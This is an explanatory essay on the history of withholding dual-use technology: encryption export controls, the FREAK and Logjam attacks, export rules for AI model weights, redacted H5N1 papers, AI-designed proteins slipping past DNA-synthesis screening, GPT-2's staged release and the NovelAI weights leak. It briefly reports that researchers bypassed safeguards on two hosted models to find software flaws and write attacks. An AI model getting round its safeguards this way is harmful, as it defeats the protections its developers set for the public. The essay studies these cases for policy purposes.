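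The policy could have succeeded in delaying strong encryption and still done more harm than good. The public cannot measure the intelligence gained from weak encryption, because the results are secret. The delay mostly affected casual users, few of whom interested intelligence agencies, and weak keys also exposed these users to criminals. Some American customers got weaker products too, since a company that could not export its strong version might decide that maintaining two versions was not worth the cost.

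### Bernstein and the January 2000 rule

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. It turned a hash function, which reduces a message to a short fingerprint, into a method of encryption. The government did not restrict hash functions of this kind, so a short piece of published code could turn an uncontrolled product into a controlled one. In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department for permission to publish Snuffle and learned that it counted as a munition.

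Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. Programmers read source code to learn how a method works and write it to explain methods to each other, and this is true even though a computer can also run it. The government answered that it was regulating what the code did, regardless of any ideas in it. A district court sided with Bernstein in 1996, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. It found that the rules gave officials too much power to stop publication in advance, with too little review by judges.

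*Bernstein v. United States* had limited legal force, though it is often remembered as the case that freed encryption. The appeals court withdrew its decision later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing took place. Congress was also pressing for change. At a U.S. Senate hearing, supporters of the PROTECT Act said the bill would let companies export strong encryption whenever foreign products of the same strength existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the bill got through committee but no further. The government announced its new policy in September 1999, four months after the appeals ruling, so the ruling probably helped, but software companies and their allies in Congress had wanted the same change for years.

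The new rule took effect on 14 January 2000. Anyone could now post open encryption source code online as long as they sent the government the web address or a copy. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists further conditions for commercial products: a review before sale, reports after export, and a licence process for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. Mozilla published its SSL source code four weeks after the rule took effect.

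The old rules had been especially awkward for open projects with contributors in several countries, because an American who helped foreigners write encryption could break the law without sending them any code. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000) describes how the rules restricted American developers and businesses that wanted to join or sponsor such projects. The draft was dated 9 January 2000, five days before the rules changed.

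### FREAK and Logjam: weak modes left in place

Software continued to support export-strength encryption long after the law stopped requiring it. When a browser connects to a website, they first agree on an encryption method both support. American servers in the 1990s had to support both weak and strong methods, or foreign browsers could not connect. Foreign programs such as SSLeay also supported the weak methods, and its successor OpenSSL kept them. After 2000 almost nobody needed the weak methods, but removing them might break some old system, and keeping them seemed harmless.

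In March 2015 researchers at Microsoft, the French research institute Inria and elsewhere announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server changes the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit RSA key, the longest the old export rules normally allowed for exchanging keys. Browsers should reject a weak key they did not request, but a bug in several major browsers made them accept it. The attacker can then work out the secret half of the key in several hours, for about $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same temporary key until restarted, so breaking one key could expose many connections. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the public website of the National Security Agency, whose work the export rules had protected.

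A University of Michigan team scanned the internet and found that 26.3% of all servers offering encrypted web pages accepted the old export RSA keys. The share was 36.7% among servers with certificates trusted by browsers and 9.6% among servers for the million most popular sites. An attack also required a browser with the bug, so these figures are upper limits on the share of connections at risk.

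Logjam followed in May 2015. It uses a similar trick against Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. It exploits a weakness in the protocol itself, so it could work even against a browser without bugs. Diffie-Hellman needs a large prime number, and many servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculations for one prime, the researchers could break an individual connection that used it in about a minute. They found that 8.4% of the million most popular sites with encrypted pages were vulnerable, as were 3.4% of all sites with trusted certificates.

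Browser makers and server owners fixed most of this within months, and nobody has shown that criminals used either attack on a large scale before then. Still, the problem resulted directly from how the government chose to restrict encryption. MIT left encryption out of Kerberos altogether, so foreigners had to add a proper replacement. Netscape instead exported a browser with weakened encryption that worked with everything else, so servers around the world had to keep supporting it.

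### Export rules for model weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that now runs these controls, extended them to the weights of some closed AI models. The rule applied to models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that this total included fine-tuning but not collecting training data. Published weights were exempt. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg adds that closed models less powerful than the best open ones were also exempt, however much computing went into them.

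The reasoning behind that second exemption resembles that of the test in the PROTECT Act: a government gains little by restricting something when foreigners can download an equivalent. The exemption also meant that the controls would have narrowed every time a developer anywhere, including in China, published a stronger model.

The rule never had any practical effect. Companies had to start complying with most of it on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. The department formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026 through a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's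 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule also deletes the entry for model weights from the list of controlled items. It restricts advanced chips, including remote use of large numbers of them by companies headquartered in China.

In late 2026, no standing US export rule singles out model weights, but the government can still order an individual company to get a licence. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed one before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two new hosted models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) links the order to reports that researchers had bypassed the safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both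 models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the government had seen. Software companies had likewise argued in the 1990s that substitutes were available, and Anthropic had a similar commercial interest in making that argument. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began.

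The order's legal basis is doubtful. Export law has usually treated remote use of software as a service, because the customer never receives the program. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that getting answers from a hosted model does not transfer the model's technology to the user, whereas handing over the weights probably would count as an export. The rules also exclude software that is already published. On this reading, the weights hardest to control under export law are those anyone can download, which would also be the most useful to a foreign army because no developer can cut off its access. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that the controls can still work if they apply at the right points.

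A law requiring a licence to publish weights would raise Bernstein's question again. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends including free-speech protections in any licensing system. Bernstein was able to argue that programmers read source code to learn from each other, but hardly anyone reads a file of several hundred billion numbers for that purpose, so a developer who wanted to publish weights would probably need a different argument.

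## Life-science papers published with details withheld

Scientists can publish what they found and leave out how they did it, much as a lab can share part of a program and withhold the rest. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two teams of flu researchers to do this, and within about six months both teams had published in full. Later attempts to withhold biological details went better, mainly because the researchers decided beforehand who could see the details or when to release them.

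Anyone can run a leaked program, but repeating a virology experiment takes a laboratory, the right materials and years of training. Cutting the methods from a paper therefore makes little difference to casual misusers. It may delay skilled attackers, but it also delays other scientists.

### The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The virologist Peter Palese argued that the true death rate was lower, because the confirmed cases left out infected people who weren't ill enough to go to hospital. Even a much lower death rate would be catastrophic if the virus spread easily between people, so virologists wanted to know whether it could start to spread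 that way.

Two teams with US government funding, Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, each made a version of bird flu that spread between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers use ferrets as a stand-in for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the press reported it that month. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

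US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both drafts. The board had no legal authority to stop publication or require changes, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In December it voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full and asked the journals to cut the details needed to repeat the work. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after submission to a journal.

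*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that the plan was to publish the shortened papers in March 2012 and give the full details to authorised researchers. In January, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of experiment.

In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts to Geneva, where they agreed to extend the pause, delay both papers and then publish them in full. UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012) reports that they saw more public health benefit in publishing the full papers later than in urgently publishing only part of each. Some participants had a stake in the decision. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) lists Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the US institute that had funded them among those present.

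The US board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised drafts. Fouchier's revision made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it, contrary to what many people had assumed from the early press reports. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some further revision. The board still saw a danger of misuse but said the new information had "changed the board's risk-benefit calculation", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The US government accepted the advice in April.

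The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper to an American journal, because it held that his methods fell under European export controls on dangerous pathogens. Fouchier at first threatened to publish without a licence, then applied under protest and received one in late April. Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the rules exempt basic scientific research. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. Two years later an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, so the case, like Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption code, left unsettled whether a scientist needs a licence to publish.

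*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Readers got the details four to six months after the board asked the journals to remove them.

### Why the redaction failed

*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts the chair's explanation that the board did not intend to withhold the details from people with a legitimate need to know. But no system existed for giving the full text only to those people. Some organisation would have had to hold the papers, decide which of the world's flu laboratories qualified, and stop recipients from passing copies on. US export law made this harder, because it exempts openly published research, and a paper sent only to selected foreigners might lose the exemption. Without such a system, redaction would have kept the details from nearly everyone who had a good use for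 them.

Health agencies thought the withheld details would help them track the virus. Laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks collect virus samples from poultry and patients. If they knew which mutations had let the virus spread between ferrets, they could look for the same changes in their samples and give early warning. Refusing these countries the results of research on their own viruses would also have put at risk the new rules for sharing samples and benefits, which WHO's members had agreed on only in May 2011. Indonesia and other affected countries had complained for years that they supplied samples and got little in return.

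The attempt at secrecy also came late. Fouchier had described the work at a conference, and editors, peer reviewers, board members and colleagues had read the drafts. A capable foreign laboratory could already learn from the newspapers that the experiment was possible.

### The case against publishing

Six members of the board still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, and some outside experts thought the reversal was a mistake. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, that the organisers of the March meeting had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication.

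Critics doubted that knowing the mutations would help surveillance much. Many of the countries where H5N1 circulated tested few samples and got the genetic results weeks or months later, too late to stop an outbreak. The virus might also become transmissible through different mutations, so a laboratory that found none of the published ones could not rule out danger. Critics weighed this uncertain benefit against a small chance of a pandemic, which would harm people in every country, and noted that nobody can take back a published method. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* adds that the board had a secondary worry about accidents, which could happen even without ill intent if other laboratories tried to repeat the experiments.

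No one has shown that either paper has been misused. This is only weak evidence that publishing was safe, because misuse was unlikely in any one year, and the methods remain available as laboratory work gets cheaper and easier. The critics were probably right that surveillance in 2012 was too slow to make good use of the mutations. But by then they had no workable way to withhold the details, and the best time to consider the danger was before the US government paid for the experiments. The government seems to have drawn the same lesson. The day before the board announced its reversal, the government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to review the risks of research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins.

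### The botulinum sequence: a condition for release

In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They had found it in bacteria from a sick infant. The standard antitoxins, which are antibodies doctors use to neutralise the poison, did not appear to work against this type. After consulting several US government agencies, the team published its findings in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but withheld the toxin's gene sequence until a treatment was available.

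Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. The toxin was therefore less dangerous than it had first appeared, and there was no longer a reason to withhold its sequence, which became public about a year after the first report.

Withholding the sequence was easier than redacting the flu papers. The authors could remove that single item and still have a useful paper, since doctors don't need the sequence to watch for unusual cases of botulism. The authors also withheld it willingly, before anyone outside a small circle had seen it. Most importantly, a laboratory could test whether the condition for release had been met, whereas in the H5N1 case nobody had said what would have to change before the missing methods could be published.

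Without the sequence, however, outside scientists could not properly check whether the toxin was new. When they finally analysed it, they found a hybrid of two known types, which helps explain why an existing antitoxin worked. They might have learned this sooner with earlier access, so the secrecy may have prolonged the uncertainty that prompted it. It probably did little to hinder a state weapons programme, because other types of botulinum toxin were already well known.

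### AI-designed proteins and the screening of DNA orders

Scientists routinely order custom-made DNA from companies that synthesise it. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with known dangerous genes, and they investigate any match. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues call this step a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes physical material.

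In 2023, a group led by Microsoft researchers was preparing for an October workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington. It used AI to write alternative versions of the genetic code for ricin, a poison from castor beans, and sent them to four DNA-synthesis companies. Virtually all of the potentially harmful sequences passed the companies' screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and told the researchers that they probably didn't want to distribute it.

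They followed the practice of computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can repair it before telling the public. The group worked confidentially with screening companies on a larger test and on software updates before posting its first public report in December 2024, about 14 months after the workshop. The full paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

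In the larger test, thousands of AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins got past the original software. After the updates, the screening tools caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to still be harmful. This is a large improvement, but the figure can't be compared directly with the ricin trial, which used different sequences. The researchers judged by computer which variants were likely to work and did not make the proteins, so the number of dangerous designs that got through, before or after the updates, is unknown. The software looks for relatives of proteins already known to be harmful. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, a British press office, on the day of the paper's release, one scientist called predicting entirely new harmful proteins "a significant future challenge".

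The authors withheld the sensitive data and some of the code from the paper and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Scientists can apply to IBBIS, which checks who they are and why they want the material. It sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, and successful applicants sign agreements that limit what they may do with it. The arrangement also allows material to be released later if it stops being sensitive. *Science* accepted the arrangement as a condition of publishing.

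The flu papers had no such organisation, but here the researchers arranged one before publication. The head start was less secure than the managed access, because the group had used design software that anyone could download, and another team could have found and exploited the same weakness at any time. Managed access also has a drawback for honest scientists, because a researcher whom IBBIS turns down cannot fully check the study.

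### US policy in late 2026

Since the H5N1 dispute, the US government has relied less on editing finished papers and more on deciding which experiments to fund. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, goes furthest by banning federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways and could seriously damage society. The seven include increasing transmissibility and changing which species an agent can infect, so the ban would almost certainly cover the ferret experiments today. The policy replaces those from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

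Researchers whose work might fall under the ban can still get funding if a new independent body reviews the proposal and finds that the ban does not cover it. If an experiment unexpectedly produces a prohibited result, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that violates the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Privately funded laboratories that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures.

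The policy barely covers publication. Journals "should consider" setting up special reviews for risky papers, and a funder can require researchers to warn a journal before submitting such a paper. There is no general power to order a redaction and no national equivalent of IBBIS.

The policy is also less strict about computational research than laboratory work. Purely computational research, including AI models for biology and their use to design new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The ordinary rules apply once someone proposes to make a designed agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor this area, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

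Scientists disagree about the policy, partly because much depends on how agencies interpret it. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls on risky pathogen research, said it might turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to Reardon (2026), *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

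Much of the new system was not yet running in November 2026. *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes for its researchers, still stated that the potentially dangerous work NIH had already identified was paused until NIH set its own requirements.

On 5 November the White House also issued a policy on DNA screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. Machines that print DNA in a laboratory will have to refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

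NTI, a non-profit group that campaigns for a law covering all suppliers, points out that the policy does not bind private buyers or the companies that sell only to them. A university laboratory will have to use a certified supplier for every order, but a privately funded attacker can look for a company that does not screen at all, where the updates that Wittmann and colleagues helped to develop have no effect.

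## GPT-2's staged release in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit lab, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version because people might misuse it. It released successively larger versions, ending with the full model nine months later. OpenAI explained in outline how it had built GPT-2 and at first withheld the finished model, whereas the board in the H5N1 case wanted the methods cut from the papers. Anyone with enough computing power could try to rebuild GPT-2, and several groups did.

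### What OpenAI feared and what it kept

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it continued in the same style, often coherently for a page or more, but it made odd mistakes, such as describing fires under water. Users usually needed a few tries to get a good passage, though on familiar topics such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable.

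OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists possible misuses of GPT-2: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). People were already doing all of these by hand, but OpenAI was concerned that the model would make them cheaper to do on a large scale.

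OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish their copy, and hoped only to limit how many groups could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do about such models.

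Many commentators in the press and on Twitter said OpenAI wanted publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model against a public appeal to open it, and challenged the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

In February, OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI revised its position in May and began to describe the plan as a staged release. Until then, outsiders could not have known whether OpenAI would ever release the full model.

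| Parameters | Date of release | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February 2019 | None |
| 355 million | May 2019 | About 3 months |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 | 187 days |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | 264 days |

(OpenAI first miscounted the two smallest models, so older articles call them 117M and 345M.)

### What OpenAI and its partners learned while the public waited

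*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as an attempt to gain time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI did part of the testing itself and shared the larger models with research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Its standard agreement allowed only non-commercial research. Partners could not pass the model on, had to report to OpenAI every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

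*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes a test by Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her colleague Miles McCain of whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. They picked out the most readable stories by hand. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles.

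Kreps and McCain ran a second test in which a program cleaned up the text, because a spammer would not want to pick stories by hand. They showed stories from each model to 200 people, who rated how believable, accurate and clear they were. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. Several readers noticed mistakes, and some suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story. All the stories continued the opening of a single article about a North Korean cargo ship, so the results may not apply to other kinds of writing.

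OpenAI said the small gap between the two largest models made it more inclined to release the last one. That gap also means that withholding the largest model for the final 11 weeks kept little from anyone who wanted to generate fake news, because the model released in August was nearly as capable.

GPT-2's text was hard to detect reliably. A simple detector was 88% accurate on the smallest model's output but only 74% accurate on the largest model's, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's best detector reached about 95% on the largest model, which OpenAI did not think was good enough to use alone. Earlier that year, it had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9%. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website come from a machine, a detector that is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of post will catch 95 of the machine's posts and wrongly flag 495 written by people, so about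 five in six of the posts it flags will be human-written.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. Each version produced propaganda that mostly kept to its ideology. An existing detector, built for a similar model called Grover, was much worse at spotting this text than at spotting ordinary GPT-2 output. But it rarely flagged human writing as machine-generated, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be grounds for suspicion.

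OpenAI also watched public forums where people had organised disinformation or abuse before. It found people with little understanding of machine learning discussing how GPT-2 could be misused. This discussion had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had written code to misuse the model. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such monitoring cannot detect a state or a careful criminal group. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, and expected the staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills.

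### A full-size copy by August

GPT-2 was easy to describe because it used the design of OpenAI's previous model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

None of those groups had published a full-size copy by 20 August. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling, published one before the end of the month. Their paper, *OpenGPT-2*, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 at cloud prices, although Google provided the computing. They adapted the code for Grover and reused most of its settings. Following the description in OpenAI's paper, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. That paper said little about how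 OpenAI had cleaned its data, and the students could not get an answer from the GPT-2 team, so they decided for themselves how to clean theirs.

The students' model and the original had similar perplexity scores on most of the test collections. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model's prediction is split between at each step, so a lower score is better. The students gave two reasons for publishing: many others could do the same work, and large language models were then the best tools for detecting text from similar models.

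The full-size model therefore stayed scarce for a little over six months, about ten weeks less than OpenAI's own schedule.

### Connor Leahy's decision not to release

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had tried to replicate GPT-2 earlier. According to his account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he spent around 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google gave him free use of its AI chips through a research programme, without a formal application, and he trained the final model in about a week. In June 2019 he announced that he would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

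Leahy still planned to publish after talking to three OpenAI employees for about an hour. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, Leahy stood by most of his earlier arguments about GPT-2 itself, but he now cared more about future systems. Someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, he argued, and by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. If people mocked or undercut a lab for delaying a release, the next lab would be less likely to delay.

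His model also turned out to be poor. With OpenAI's help, Leahy tested it properly and reported the perplexity scores in *Addendum*:

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. He blamed differences in training, since he had to guess some of the details because OpenAI had not released its training code. The missing code therefore slowed at least one capable outsider, though Leahy thought he had found the problems and could easily fix them.

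Some commenters called Leahy's decision symbolic, since the model could do little harm. Leahy partly agreed, but thought someone might use it as a head start on a better model. His code repository later offered the 1.5-billion-parameter model for download, with a note that it had not matched the original's performance.

Leahy went on to lead EleutherAI, a volunteer group that publishes open language models. He later said that the group had delayed publishing some discoveries and had never released others, because it judged them dangerous to spread. He added that EleutherAI had never believed in releasing everything and would not release models that advanced the state of the art. He gave no details of the withheld findings, so outsiders cannot tell how long they stayed scarce or whether anyone else wanted them. OpenAI's public refusal attracted critics and imitators within months, but a group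 can avoid both by not mentioning what it withholds.

### From $43,000 to less than $100

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has published a series of small training programs. One of them, nanochat, measures how cheaply anyone can now match GPT-2's average score on 22 standard tests of language and knowledge. nanochat's *Leaderboard* estimates that OpenAI's original run used 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000, which is close to the Brown students' $50,000.

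Willison (2025) reports in *nanochat* that in October 2025, nanochat needed about 12 hours on a rented machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips to do slightly better than GPT-2. At $24 an hour, this cost roughly $290. By the end of January 2026, Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, had reduced it to 3.04 hours and $73. That is about 590 times cheaper than in 2019, an average fall of about 60% a year over seven years.

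Karpathy credits better chips, faster software, improved training methods and cleaner data. Many of the improvements came from another open project, modded-nanogpt. By 14 March 2026 the record was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects. At the same rental price, that run costs about $40, which makes the yearly factor about 2.7. AI agents found some of the latest savings. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports that the agents tried about 700 changes on their own and that around 20 of them helped, cutting the time from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

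The training cost fell by a factor of about 2.1 a year from 2019 to October 2025, then sevenfold in the next five months. Much of the recent drop probably reflects how hard Karpathy and others were working on this one target, since a cheaper method may have been possible earlier without anyone looking for it. The figures cover only the final training run, not wages or failed experiments. Also, a model with the same test scores might not write equally convincing fake news.

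Still, they give an idea of what would have happened if OpenAI had never released the full model and nobody else had published a copy. In 2019 a company or government could easily have paid $43,000, but a casual misuser would not have. If the cost fell 2.5-fold each year, it would have dropped below $1,000 in early 2023. Withholding the model permanently would have kept it from casual misusers for a few more years at most, and they could have downloaded a better model from another lab well before training their own became cheap.

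### Whether the delay prevented any misuse

By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". This doesn't settle whether the caution had been needless, as critics could argue, or had worked, as supporters could. For most of that time the public did not have the full model, so people could hardly have misused it on a large scale even if they had wanted to.

The models that were already public are better evidence. Anyone could download the 774-million-parameter model for 11 weeks before the final release, and the Brown students' full-size copy for about ten. Both could write fairly believable news stories, yet OpenAI found nobody building tools to misuse them. This suggests that casual misusers had little interest in text of this quality. One likely reason is that a person still had to check GPT-2's output, which removed much of the saving for a spammer. But 11 weeks is a short time,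 and OpenAI could see only what people discussed in public. The delay probably prevented little misuse, though nobody could have known that in February.

Researchers without an OpenAI partnership had to wait for the larger GPT-2 models or build their own. A well-funded attacker could have built one faster than most of these researchers.

Jack Clark, who helped write the original announcement and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his comparison with financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Clark saw a danger in using imagined future risks to justify present policy, especially when the policy gives governments powers they are unlikely to give up.

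The best argument for the delay is that it was useful practice. OpenAI published its sharing agreement for other labs to copy, and it released its detector and about 250,000 text samples from each model under each setting so others could build better detectors. The team behind Grover and the AI company Hugging Face also held back their largest models at first. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule, even though other groups had released larger models since August, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

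OpenAI chose its own partners for the staged release, and a researcher who wanted to keep early access might hesitate to publish unflattering results. To address this problem, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested that a neutral board should decide who gets early access.

Labs still stage their releases, including in 2026 for models that are good at finding security flaws. The method depends on keeping the weights secure until the planned date. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, but Stability AI failed to do it with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. In 2022 Stability AI gave people hosted access to the model before publishing the weights, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

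## NovelAI's private version of Stable Diffusion and its leak

Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022 despite the early leak. The model turns a written description into an image. Stability AI (2023) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that, by some measures, developer interest in the model had grown faster than in any other open software project in recent history. NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with AI, was an early user and trained a better private version for anime-style pictures. An intruder stole NovelAI's version about six weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release.

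NovelAI kept its version private to make money from it. Subscribers could choose between a curated model and a full one that also made sexual images, so preventing misuse can't have been the main reason. But model weights withheld to prevent misuse can leak just as NovelAI's did.

### What NovelAI changed

NovelAI had research access to Stable Diffusion before its launch and described about three months of work in a technical article. One problem was that Stable Diffusion had learned from square pictures. Training software processes several pictures at once and needs them to be the same size, so developers usually cut a square from the middle of each. A picture of a king might then lose the crown but keep the label "crown", and the trained model often drew people without heads or feet. NovelAI instead sorted its pictures into groups by shape and filled each training batch from a single group.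 Most pictures then lost fewer than 32 pixels at the edge.

NovelAI also changed how the model processes a prompt. A program called CLIP converts the words into numbers in a series of layers, and Stable Diffusion uses the output of the last layer. NovelAI found that the second-to-last layer kept the ideas in a prompt more separate. With the last layer, a prompt for the turquoise-haired cartoon singer Hatsune Miku in a red dress tended to turn her hair and eyes red as well. CLIP accepts only 75 tokens at a time, so NovelAI split longer prompts into as many as three pieces, converted each one separately and joined the results.

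The last improvement was a small add-on network, which NovelAI called a hypernetwork. It steers pictures towards a particular style or subject by adjusting the model's calculations where the text influences the image, without changing the model's own weights. NovelAI found that this sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, especially when there were few example pictures.

A programmer who knew about two of these changes, longer prompts and the use of the second-to-last layer, could add them without training anything, because the public model could already make some use of both. The benefit of uncropped pictures came only from training, so anyone who wanted it had to repeat the training or get NovelAI's weights.

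### October 2022

NovelAI opened its image generator to subscribers on 3 October 2022. Three days later, someone broke into its code repositories. The weights and source code, which NovelAI had kept private, were soon circulating on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and through file-sharing networks.

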